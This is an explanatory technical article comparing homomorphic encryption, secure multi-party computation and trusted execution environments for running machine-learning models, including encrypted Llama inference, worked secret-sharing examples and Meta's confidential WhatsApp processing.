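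### Replacing softmax with polynomials

A company that can only add and multiply is limited to calculating polynomials, such as 1 + x + x²/2. Language models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots. The best-known operation of this kind is softmax, which the model uses in attention to set how much each token influences the others. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a list, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

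Engineers replace these functions with polynomials that are close enough over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates eˣ well at x = −0.5, where it gives 0.604 and the true value is 0.607, but at x = −6 it gives −23 and the true value is 0.002. Covering a wider range takes a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more multiplications, more levels and perhaps another bootstrap.

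There is a way around this for softmax. The company first divides all the scores by a power of two, which brings them into a narrow range where a short polynomial works. It then undoes the division in rounds. In each round it squares every result and divides by the sum of the squares, which has the same effect as doubling the scores. For instance, results of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum of 0.52 gives 0.69 and 0.31. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called THEMIS that uses two rounds in most of the model's 32 layers and five in the last.

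The company has to fix all the ranges beforehand because it can't see how large the encrypted numbers are. Fan and colleagues ran ordinary text through the unencrypted model, recorded the largest and smallest values at each point, and added a 20% safety margin. An unusual prompt could still produce values outside these ranges. The polynomial might then give a very inaccurate result, and the server couldn't detect the error.

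With normal inputs, the loss of quality seems small. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on eight short passages. It rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when they swapped in the polynomials without encrypting anything. They haven't yet reported perplexity for the encrypted model, to which CKKS also adds noise. In a separate test, the encrypted model predicted the expected next token in all three runs.

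### The path of an encrypted prompt

Suppose a doctor wants a hosted language model to summarise a patient's notes. In the method Fan and colleagues describe, the hospital's computer splits the text into tokens and looks up the list of 4,096 numbers that represents each token. A text of 128 tokens becomes about 524,000 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts at one number per slot. The computer encrypts the numbers and sends them to the server with the evaluation keys, while the secret key stays in the hospital.

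The server can read the model's weights, so most of its work is multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones, which takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. The exception is attention, where both numbers are encrypted because both depend on the patient's notes. The model calculates a "query", a "key" and a "value" for every token, multiplies queries by keys to get the scores for softmax, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values.

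After 32 layers, with bootstrapping along the way, the server returns a ciphertext, which the hospital decrypts to find the most likely next token. The hospital does not have to do anything while the server computes. This is an advantage over MPC, where the parties exchange messages throughout the calculation.

The encryption protects the prompt and everything the server derives from it, but not necessarily the model. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights from the user, but they rely on the user to follow the protocol.

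### How long it takes

These calculations have become much faster in the last two years, mostly because of better packing and use of GPUs. THOR, a system from 2025, took 602 seconds on one A100 GPU to run BERT-Base, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Cerium does the same in 66 seconds on the same type of GPU.

For Llama 3 8B, most published times cover only "prefill", the stage in which the model reads the prompt and computes the first token of its answer. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that THEMIS took 366.4 seconds to prefill a 128-token prompt on one H100 GPU. The same job took 1,651.9 seconds with THOR's packing, which they had adapted to Llama themselves. Much of the difference came from preparing the weights. The server has to convert each diagonal of weights into a polynomial before multiplying it by a ciphertext, and the adapted THOR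 packing needed 425,984 such polynomials per layer. THEMIS arranges the data so that it can reuse each converted diagonal for several ciphertexts, which cut the preparation time in the model's first layer from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) soon overtook THEMIS as the fastest system, cutting the time on one H100 to 94.5 seconds in November.

| System | Task | Processors | Time |
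|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | one A100 | 602 s |
| Cerium | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | one A100 | 66 s |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 370 s |
| THEMIS | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 366 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | eight B200s | 43 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
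| No encryption | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 0.03 s |

How the mathematics is arranged still seems to matter more than the code that runs it. TurboFHE is about four times as fast as Cerium on one H100 in the table, but most of this gain probably comes from using a different version of the Llama calculation, not from TurboFHE's own software, which plans how to divide the work between processors. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's version in both systems, a single layer took about 10.6 seconds in each. TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds come from a version they rebuilt from the published description of another system, Sylph.

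Even at 94.5 seconds, the encrypted model is about 3,000 times slower than the unencrypted one on the same processor. In TurboFHE, eight H100s are only 3.7 times as fast as one, partly because many of the bootstraps in softmax have to run one after another.

Homomorphic encryption also requires much more memory. The weights of Llama 3 8B normally take up about 16 gigabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that they would take up 112 terabytes once converted into polynomials, far more than a server can hold. Their main contribution is to store repeated patterns in the weights only once, which reduces the total to 982 gigabytes without changing the result.

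Processing the prompt produces only the first token of the answer. To generate the rest, an ordinary model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, so that it needs to process only one new token at a time. The cache is awkward to use under encryption because it grows with every token, while most packing methods are designed for a fixed size. Yu and colleagues designed a packing that can add new tokens with little computation. In February 2026, they reported just under 100 seconds per generated token for Llama 3 8B on a GPU. At that rate, a 100-token summary would take nearly three hours.

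### Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot anyone can try

On 30 November 2026 the Belgian-American company Belfort put an encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B online as Bel-0. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) that it runs on eight B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and generates two tokens per second, more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* page gives a slightly lower speed of 1.7 tokens per second, at which the 100-token summary would take about a minute.

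That is a big step, and it makes overnight jobs such as classifying documents plausible, but not live conversation. Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, perhaps 90 English words, and a prompt and its answer together can't exceed 513 tokens. It doesn't retain earlier questions, and it serves one person at a time. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B is also well behind today's best models, as Belfort acknowledges.

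The preview doesn't keep anyone's questions private. According to the limitations page, all its users share one secret key, although De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key to read the answer. Belfort has also published the seed from which it generates this key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. Belfort tells visitors not to enter real sensitive data. Bel-0 is good evidence that a server can run a language model on encrypted input at this speed, but a hospital couldn't use the public version for patients' notes.

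Belfort says the preview uses a shared key for convenience, and reports that testers have already used the system with their own keys. Separate keys are hard to support because each secret key comes with about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys, which the user has to upload once and the server has to store. The upload would take an hour at 100 megabits per second, and a thousand users with separate keys would need 45 terabytes of storage. A hospital could manage this by using one key for all its staff, but a person with a phone would find it much harder. Belfort plans to give each user or organisation its own key in later versions.

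### Small models and private lookups

Homomorphic encryption is much closer to everyday use for small models. HEIR, a compiler developed at Google, converts a program written for readable data into one that runs on encrypted data, so the programmer doesn't have to arrange the slots and rotations by hand.

*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026), written by one of HEIR's developers, reports the speed of several examples. One is a three-layer model that detects credit card fraud, which takes about two seconds per transaction on a single processor thread, compared with half a millisecond without encryption. This 4,000-fold slowdown is similar to the figures for Llama, but two seconds is short enough for many purposes. The model is an easy case because the transaction fits into one ciphertext and the calculation is short enough to need no bootstrapping. The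 two seconds exclude the time for sending data and setting up keys.

Larger examples take longer. A model that detects anomalies in network traffic needs 30 seconds, a recommender system five minutes, and a ten-layer network that detects a spoken keyword 20 minutes. GPUs are much faster. Kun's colleagues have run the recommender on one in about half a second, only 50 times slower than the unencrypted version on a CPU. Kun says that for some small problems the times "could be called reasonable if you squint".

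The hospital's model for predicting disease from age and a few blood values is probably closer in size to the fraud detector than to Llama. Jayashankar and colleagues also suggest genetic risk models as a use, because a clinician can wait several seconds for a result and a genome is too sensitive to show to an outside company. Their other suggestions include searching a law firm's documents and checking bank transactions for money laundering. In each case, someone outside the organisation has a useful model, and nobody needs an instant answer.

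Apple already uses homomorphic encryption on a large scale for lookups. When someone searches their iPhone photos for a landmark, the phone must match them against an index of places too big to store on the device. A model on the phone picks out the part of a photo that might show a landmark and turns it into a short list of numbers. The phone encrypts this list and sends it to Apple's server, which calculates how similar it is to entries in the index and returns the encrypted scores. Only the phone can decrypt the scores and see which place matches.

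To save time, the server searches only the section of the index that the phone asks for. The choice of section isn't encrypted and gives a rough hint about the picture, so Apple needs other protections besides homomorphic encryption. It sends requests through a relay that hides the phone's internet address, and has phones mix some fake requests with the real ones. It uses differential privacy to measure how well the fake requests hide the real ones.

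A related technique, private information retrieval, lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the server learning which one. Suppose a database contains the entries 4, 9 and 1, and a user wants the second. The user sends encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each by the corresponding entry and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 0×4 + 1×9 + 0×1 = 9. The ciphertexts all look random, so the server can't tell which one contains the 1. The server has to include every entry in the calculation, because to leave one out it would have to know that the user didn't want it. Apple uses private information retrieval to let iPhones identify an unknown caller without telling the company that runs the database who is calling.

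### Where the protection stops

All the systems above run a finished model on encrypted input, but training a model on encrypted data is much harder. Training repeats the calculation thousands of times, and because the weights depend on the encrypted records, they are encrypted too. The server can then no longer use the faster multiplication by known weights, and it must bootstrap more often. In a 2017 competition on genomic privacy, the winning team took about six minutes to train a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on 1,579 records with 18 features each. Researchers have since trained small networks and adjusted the last layer of larger ones, but nobody trains a language model this way. A hospital that wants a cloud company to train a disease model on its encrypted records would have to settle for a simple model.

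Encryption also leaves metadata about a request visible. Belfort notes that its server can detect when a request arrives, how large it is and what network address it comes from. Jayashankar and colleagues add to this list the number of tokens the model generates and which model the user chose. If a clinic queries a model for Huntington's disease every time it sees a patient for genetic counselling, the server's operator learns something about those patients without decrypting anything.

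Encryption also doesn't prove that the server ran the right calculation. The systems described here assume an honest-but-curious server. A dishonest one could run a smaller model to save money, or return a made-up encrypted result. The hospital would decrypt a plausible risk score and have no reason to doubt it. Belfort points out that conventional AI services don't offer such proof either, but a hospital that relies on the score for treatment might still want it.

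A zero-knowledge proof could close this gap. This short piece of data would show the hospital that the server had applied the agreed model to the hospital's ciphertext, without revealing the model's weights. Checking the proof would be much faster than repeating the calculation, but producing it usually takes much more work than the calculation itself, which here is already thousands of times slower than on unencrypted data. With less computation, the hospital could instead mix in some test patients whose correct scores it already knows. The server can't recognise them because they are encrypted, so it would risk being caught if it cheated often.

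The hospital can also leak its secret key by sharing a decrypted result that still contains noise. In the toy scheme, the decrypted value was 499 before rounding. If the hospital shares 499 instead of 5, the company learns that 101 − 86·s = 499 modulo 1,000. The only solutions are 7 and 507, so the company has almost found the secret key. CKKS is vulnerable to this attack because its results are approximate and still contain the noise. The cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio demonstrated such key recovery against CKKS software in 2021. The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to a result before sharing it, which makes the result somewhat less accurate.

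Homomorphic encryption gives no output privacy, and encrypting queries may make membership inference and data extraction harder to detect. A provider that can read queries can notice someone testing the model with one patient record after another, or trying to make it reproduce its training data. When the queries and answers are encrypted, the provider sees only that a user is sending a lot of queries. A provider that offers encrypted access to a model trained on sensitive records therefore has more reason to train it with differential privacy.

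## Splitting data between parties: secure multi-party computation

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, but it must compute on ciphertexts far larger than the data they encrypt. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the hospital instead splits each number into random-looking shares and sends them to several servers run by different organisations, which compute on the shares together. Each share is about the size of an ordinary number, so most of the arithmetic is fast. However, the servers must exchange messages during the calculation, and the hospital must trust their operators not to combine the shares.

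Schneider's *Private Machine Learning via Multi-Party Computation* traces the use of MPC for neural networks back to a protocol from 2006.

### Adding without communication

Suppose the hospital wants two servers to compute with the secret numbers 6 and 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits of a result count. To share the 6, the hospital picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 83, and sends it to server A. Server B gets 6 − 83 = −77, which is 23 modulo 100. The shares add up to 106, which is 6 modulo 100. To share the 7, the hospital picks 41 for server A, and server B gets 66.

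Neither server can learn anything from its share. Server A's 83 is a random number independent of the secret. Server B's 23 depends on the secret, but any other secret was equally likely to produce it. If the secret had been 50, for instance, the hospital would have produced the same 23 by picking 27 for server A. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help server B, whereas an encrypted record is safe only as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

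To add the two numbers, each server adds its own shares. Server A gets 83 + 41 = 124, or 24, and server B gets 23 + 66 = 89. Together these make 113, or 13, the right answer, and the servers haven't exchanged any messages. Multiplying by a publicly known number is just as easy. If both servers triple their shares of 6, they get 49 and 69, which add up to 118, or 18.

This method is called additive secret sharing. It suits the large tables of weights in a neural network, because a server that knows the weights can do the multiplying and adding on its own shares. Real systems usually work modulo 2⁶⁴, which is how a 64-bit processor calculates, and turn decimals into whole numbers by scaling them up.

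### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. Modulo 100, the product of 6 and 7 is (83 + 23) × (41 + 66), which includes the terms 83 × 66 and 23 × 41. Neither server can compute these terms alone, because server A holds 83 and 41 while server B holds 23 and 66.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, who proposed it in 1991. Before the calculation, someone prepares two random numbers a and b and their product c, and gives each server a share of each. Here a = 3, b = 5 and c = 15. Each server then subtracts its share of a from its share of x, the first secret, and the servers exchange results. This reveals d = x − a = 3. They do the same with b and y, the second secret, which reveals e = y − b = 2.

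Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product is

xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 15 + 15 + 6 + 6 = 42

Both servers know d and e, so each can compute its part of this sum from its own shares of a, b and c. Only Server A adds d·e, so that it is counted once.

| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 83 | 23 | 6 |
| y | 41 | 66 | 7 |
| a | 58 | 45 | 3 |
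| b | 12 | 93 | 5 |
| c | 70 | 45 | 15 |
| d = x − a | 25 | 78 | 3, revealed |
| e = y − b | 29 | 73 | 2, revealed |
| xy | 28 | 14 | 42 |

Server A sees its own column and server B's shares of d and e. It therefore knows that x is 3 more than a. But a could be any number from 0 to 99, so x could be too. If x were 50, a would be 47. The same reasoning applies to y and to server B.

The servers must discard the triple after one use. If they reused a for another patient whose value was 9, they would reveal d = 6. Comparing this with the first patient's d = 3 would show that the second patient's value was 3 higher.

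A third party called a dealer can prepare the triples without seeing any patient data. Two servers can also produce them without a dealer, but this takes extra computation and messages. In either case, the work can happen before the records arrive, and many published timings leave it out.

### Comparing numbers

Neural networks also have to compare numbers. For example, a common operation called ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In arithmetic modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 can stand for −50 to −1. If server A holds 83 and server B holds 23, the secret is 6. If server B holds 11 instead, the secret is 94, which stands for −6. Server A holds 83 in both cases, so its share doesn't reveal whether the secret is positive.

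One method, the garbled circuit, breaks the calculation down into simple logic gates such as AND and OR. One party, the garbler, replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire of the circuit with two random labels. For each gate, it encrypts a small table so that someone with one label for each input can unlock only the label for the correct output. The other party, the evaluator, works through the circuit without knowing which labels mean 0 and which mean 1. It first gets the labels for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver chooses one of the sender's two messages without the sender learning which. Baum and Buxbaum note that garbled circuits take a fixed number of message rounds, however long the calculation, but need several ciphertexts for every bit of data. They suit ReLU and finding the largest of several numbers, especially when messages are slow to arrive.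 They are poorly suited to large matrix multiplications because multiplying even two 64-bit numbers takes thousands of gates.

The fastest recent systems use function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, between the servers. Suppose the servers need to test whether x = 6 is positive. The dealer has picked a random mask, 30, and given each server a share of it, so the servers can reveal x + 30 = 36 without revealing x. The dealer has also written a table with 100 entries, which contains a 1 wherever the masked number stands for a positive x and a 0 elsewhere, and split every entry into two random shares. At entry 36, server A's share is 91 and server B's is 10, which add up to 1 modulo 100. The servers now hold shares of the answer "yes", but neither can read it from its own share. With 64-bit numbers the table would be too long to store, so cryptographers compress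 it into two keys of about a kilobyte each. Function secret sharing suits ReLU, maximums and the functions inside softmax, because each server looks up its share of the answer on its own and the servers exchange few messages.

In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) measured how much function secret sharing reduces communication between the servers. Their model predicts how strongly a secret drug candidate binds to a known protein, which takes 12,624 comparisons. When the servers compared numbers bit by bit, each sent 13.2 megabytes per prediction in 1,549 rounds. With function secret sharing, each sent 0.5 megabytes in 37 rounds.

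MPC lets the servers compare values, so they can use a different formula for each range of a function's inputs, whereas homomorphic encryption has to approximate the whole function with a single polynomial. For example, the activation function GELU is almost exactly 0 for inputs below −4 and almost equal to its input above 3, so *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses polynomials only for inputs in between.

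### When the operators collude

If server A's operator sends the 83 to server B's operator, server B can add its own 23 and recover the secret. The operators don't have to break any encryption, and the hospital would see nothing unusual. The dealer can also recover the secret if either server sends it d = 3, because it already has a = 3 and can calculate that x = 6.

Cryptographers classify protocols by how many parties an attacker can control before the protocol fails. Honest-majority protocols are safe only while more than half the parties are honest, whereas dishonest-majority protocols stay safe even if only one is. Two-server protocols belong to the second group, because if an attacker controls one server, the one honest server left is not a majority.

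Adding a server doesn't always make collusion harder. In one common design with three servers, the hospital splits each number into three shares and gives each server a different two. Multiplying two secrets then produces nine products of shares, and at least one server holds both factors of each, so the servers don't need Beaver triples. But any two servers together hold all three shares, so two dishonest operators can still read the data, and there are now three pairs who could do it.

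The hospital can rule out this kind of collusion by acting as one of the two parties. It keeps one share to itself, so the cloud company has nobody to collude with. The hospital then has to compute and exchange messages throughout the calculation, which it may have hired a cloud company to avoid.

When only the server operators' promise prevents collusion, the protection depends on who those operators are. In 2015, statisticians in Estonia used MPC to link ten million tax records with half a million education records, to find out whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. The servers belonged to the state's information system authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software. The protocol protected against only one dishonest server, so someone who feared that the government would link the two databases for other purposes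 had to trust two public bodies to keep their shares apart.

A server can also cheat on its own. In the multiplication above, server B could return 15 instead of 14, and the hospital would get 43 with no sign that anything was wrong. Protocols that protect against malicious parties add checks, for example by giving several servers the same share so that they can compare messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 cryptographic systems for running transformers, the type of network behind language models, and found that 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only four protect against malicious ones.

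### Why the network matters so much

The time an MPC calculation takes is roughly

time ≈ computation + (rounds × delay per round) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)

A faster processor reduces only the first term. Processing many inputs together reduces the second term per input, because the inputs can share rounds, but each input still adds its own data to the third.

The drug model of Pentyala and colleagues, for example, won a contest at the 2026 iDASH privacy competition, where it took about 9 milliseconds per prediction on two workstations with H100 GPUs and a link of more than 1 gigabit per second. In the team's own tests on a 1-gigabit link with two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, communication took 8.6 of the 9.5 milliseconds, so better GPUs would hardly have made a difference.

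These times exclude the 78 seconds the dealer needed to prepare the keys and triples for 512 predictions. That is about 0.15 seconds per prediction, 15 times as long as the prediction itself. The competition made the task easier by treating the protein and the model's weights as public. If they had been secret too, the model would have needed about 435,000 comparisons, and each server would have had to send 41.5 megabytes per prediction.

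Distance between the servers matters even more for language models, which need many more rounds of communication. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran BERT-Base on 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds, with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU per server. Computation took most of that time because the connection was very fast. With a 4-millisecond delay and a bandwidth of 400 megabytes per second, the projected time is 9.94 seconds, nearly 90% of it communication. Keeping the servers in the same building is faster but conflicts with security, because independent organisations are less likely to do so.

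### Language models under MPC

In 2023, PUMA, a system by Dong and colleagues, became the first to run a model as large as Meta's LLaMA-7B under MPC. It used three servers and took about five minutes to generate one token. A year later, SIGMA moved the work to GPUs and used function secret sharing. It took 23 to 38 seconds per token for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues have since replaced SIGMA's hand-written protocols for functions such as softmax with ones that a compiler generates automatically. On the same GPUs, this made BERT and GPT models run 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast.

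| System | Task | Set-up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B, one token | three servers, 20-gigabit local network | about 5 min |
| SIGMA (2024) | 13-billion-parameter model, one token | two servers with GPUs | 38 s |
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B, one token | client and server, CPUs only | 832 s |
| SIGMA, rerun in 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, reading 64 tokens | two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 12.5 s |
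| FuseFSS (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B, reading 64 tokens | two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 10.6 s |

The table makes progress look faster than it was. PUMA's time covers the whole calculation, while the times for SIGMA and FuseFSS leave out key preparation. PUMA also keeps the weights secret, whereas FuseFSS treats them as public. BumbleBee is slower partly because it needs neither a dealer nor a third server. Such differences are common. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems had directly comparable published results, because one team had rebuilt the other's system.

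The keys are a serious obstacle. FuseFSS needs 160 gigabytes of them to process a single 64-token prompt, and they work only once. Generating them takes less than seven seconds, but sending them over a 10-gigabit connection would take about two minutes. TurboFHE, the fastest homomorphic system from the previous section, processes a prompt twice as long in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and doesn't require such a transfer. So MPC is probably faster once the keys are in place, but a busy service would have to send new keys continuously.

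These obstacles may explain why the models haven't grown. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run with full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, which is still smaller than the best public models, they project that SIGMA's method would take about two minutes per token and need 1.4 terabytes of keys, while PUMA's would take 27 minutes per token.

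Some systems use homomorphic encryption for the large matrix multiplications and MPC for comparisons and similar steps. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this combination to long documents and replaces the transformer with a Mamba model, which carries a running summary through the text instead of comparing every token with every other. Doubling the length of a document therefore roughly doubles the work, whereas it would quadruple the work in a transformer's attention step. A 12-layer model processed a 2,048-token document in 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU, or 36 minutes on four.

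### MPC and homomorphic encryption on the same tasks

Marcus Taubert, Adam Skuta and Thomas Lorünser of the Austrian Institute of Technology compared MPC directly with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) in *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning*. They used SPU, the software PUMA runs on, for MPC and the Concrete-ML library for FHE, both on ordinary processors without GPUs.

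| Task | MPC | FHE |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 10×10 matrices | 0.059 s | 0.028 s |
| Multiplying 100×100 matrices | 0.078 s | 2.79 s |
| ReLU on 32 numbers | 0.048 s | 8.10 s |
| Linear regression, 10 features | 0.079 s | 0.005 s |
| Linear regression, 500 features | 0.079 s | 0.078 s |

MPC took almost the same time for small and large tasks, which suggests that most of that time was fixed overhead from running the protocol. FHE had little fixed overhead but slowed down quickly as the tasks grew. It was 17 times as fast as MPC for a regression with 10 features, but only slightly faster with 500.

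MPC did much better on convolutional networks, which process images. It could handle 112×112-pixel images, while FHE was too slow for these and took up to three hours on images of 32×32 pixels or smaller.

Taubert and colleagues conclude that FHE is better for regressions and MPC for complex models, but linear regression was the only regression they ran with both techniques. Their FHE tests all used TFHE, a scheme that works on small whole numbers and bootstraps at almost every step. CKKS, which the systems that run Llama under encryption use, would probably have done far better on the larger matrices because of its packing. The MPC tests seem to have run on one machine, so they don't include the delays of a real network. With servers in different cities, MPC could lose its advantage on some of the medium-sized tasks.

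The hospital's disease model uses only age and a few blood values, so either multi-party computation or FHE would be fast enough. FHE would be easier to set up because it needs only one server and no agreement between operators.

### Training on data that organisations can't pool

MPC has a clearer advantage when the data come from several organisations. Two hospitals may each have too few patients with a rare disease to train a good model, and the law may forbid them to exchange records. With MPC, both can send shares of their records to the same servers, which train one model on both sets. Each hospital's records stay hidden from the other hospital and from the servers. Secure aggregation, which federated learning uses to add up model updates, is a special case of MPC.

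Training takes much more work than running a finished model. The weights depend on both hospitals' patient data, so the servers must keep the weights in shares as well. Multiplying a patient's data by a weight then involves two secrets and requires the servers to communicate, and they have to repeat this for every batch of records.

Companies therefore mostly train simple models this way. Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported in 2021 that they had deployed CAESAR, a system that trains a logistic regression on data from different organisations, for a risk-control task. Business records often have thousands of fields, most of them zero, and ordinary software can skip the zeros. Secret sharing turns every zero into random numbers, which the servers can't skip, so CAESAR uses homomorphic encryption for the multiplications involving these records.

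When training ends, the participants receive the agreed result in full, and MPC does not limit what it reveals. If two hospitals use MPC to count their combined patients with a rare disease and the total is 13, the hospital with six knows that the other has seven. With more participants, each can work out only the combined total for the others. But a trained model contains far more information than a single total, and anyone who receives it can try membership inference or data extraction.

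A trained model's answers can also reveal information. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA can't defend against attacks that use these answers, and they suggest differential privacy as a remedy. Schneider argues that designing MPC protocols for very simple models, such as support vector machines, is unnecessary because users can easily reconstruct these models from the answers.

MPC makes it easier to get accurate results with differential privacy. The servers can generate the noise in shares and add it before they reveal anything, so no party sees the exact result. The hospitals then need only as much noise as a trusted central party would add, and they don't have to find a party they all trust with the records.

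## Processing data inside sealed hardware: trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the processor sealed off from the machine's owner. The server decrypts the data inside it and computes on them in the ordinary way. A TEE can run far larger models than secure multi-party computation, at close to normal speed, and it needs only one company's machines rather than several operators who won't collude.

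Early TEEs sealed off a small area of memory, called an enclave, for a single program. Current ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read all their memory. With a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks that access and encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips, using a key the hypervisor never gets. Large language models also need GPUs, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onward have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

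### One private request, step by step

Meta uses TEEs for Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant in WhatsApp that someone might use to ask about a worrying blood test. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the underlying system.

Before the user types anything, a server starts a confidential virtual machine. A security processor inside the AMD chip calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the first software to load, which includes the firmware, the core of the operating system and a small start-up program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The start-up program contains the expected hash of the rest of the operating system, which in turn checks the AI service. A change anywhere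 in this chain either stops the process or shows up in a measurement. The virtual machine also compares a signed report from the GPU with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they don't match.

When the woman opens the chat, her phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying her. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay receives her internet address but cannot read her question, and Meta's gateway receives the encrypted request without her address. This makes it hard for anyone at Meta to direct a particular person's request to a tampered machine.

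The phone then asks the virtual machine for an attestation and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair. The security processor signs a report containing the software measurement, the chip's firmware version, and hashes that tie the report to the public key and the nonce. It signs with a key derived from a secret stored permanently in that particular chip.

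The app has AMD's root key built in, so it can check that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the report contains the app's own nonce and the right public key. It then checks the software against a public log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company. Meta has to submit the hash of each new version to this log, which accepts additions but no deletions. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.

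If everything matches, the phone and the virtual machine agree on a temporary encryption key, and the phone sends the encrypted question. The virtual machine decrypts it and passes it to other virtual machines that run the language model, over connections that use the same kind of attestation. The data travel to the GPU through an encrypted channel, and the GPU processes them in readable form.

The answer returns to the phone encrypted. The software has no database and discards its working data, including the model's KV cache of earlier tokens, after each request. The phone must therefore send the whole conversation again with each follow-up question.

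Web search is an exception. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per question, each no longer than 100 characters. It doesn't link them to the user's identity, and it lets users see them or turn web search off. A query that names a rare disease and a small town could still identify one person.

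### Who still has to be trusted

If the hardware works, the woman no longer has to trust Meta's administrators, the server's operating system or the hypervisor. Meta would also have no stored copy of her conversation to hand over under a court order. But she still depends on several other parties.

AMD and Nvidia could create false attestations, and Meta does not aim to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers. Outsiders also have trouble checking the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

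She also depends on whoever wrote the code. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A program that copied every question to an advertising database would still have a valid measurement, so someone has to examine the code. The log makes it hard for Meta to run a secret version without leaving a trace. Meta says it will release the software to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and their standing instructions private. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay that strongly supports the product, notes that Meta hasn't yet fully delivered the promised access.

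A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company is in a better position because it can choose which code runs and compare the attestation with its own measurement of that code.

Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to read the data. The H100 does not encrypt its memory or its links to other H100s. Meta argues that the memory is hard to reach because it sits in the same package as the processor, and that nobody sells equipment for tapping the links. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links.

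AMD also excludes some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as the timing of memory accesses. The ICO's strict test for input privacy covers such attacks.

### How much speed it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running with the protection switched on and off on one server, which had eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX.

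| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software settings | 35–39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Protection adds almost no time to the calculations themselves, because the GPU works on readable data. The delay comes from communication, so it depends heavily on the software settings. Each time the main processor gives the GPU a task, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In a test that imitated a language model, generating each token required 181 tasks and took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Bundling all the tasks into one prepared package reduced the slowdown to 4%.

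Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so it slows down more than answering questions does.

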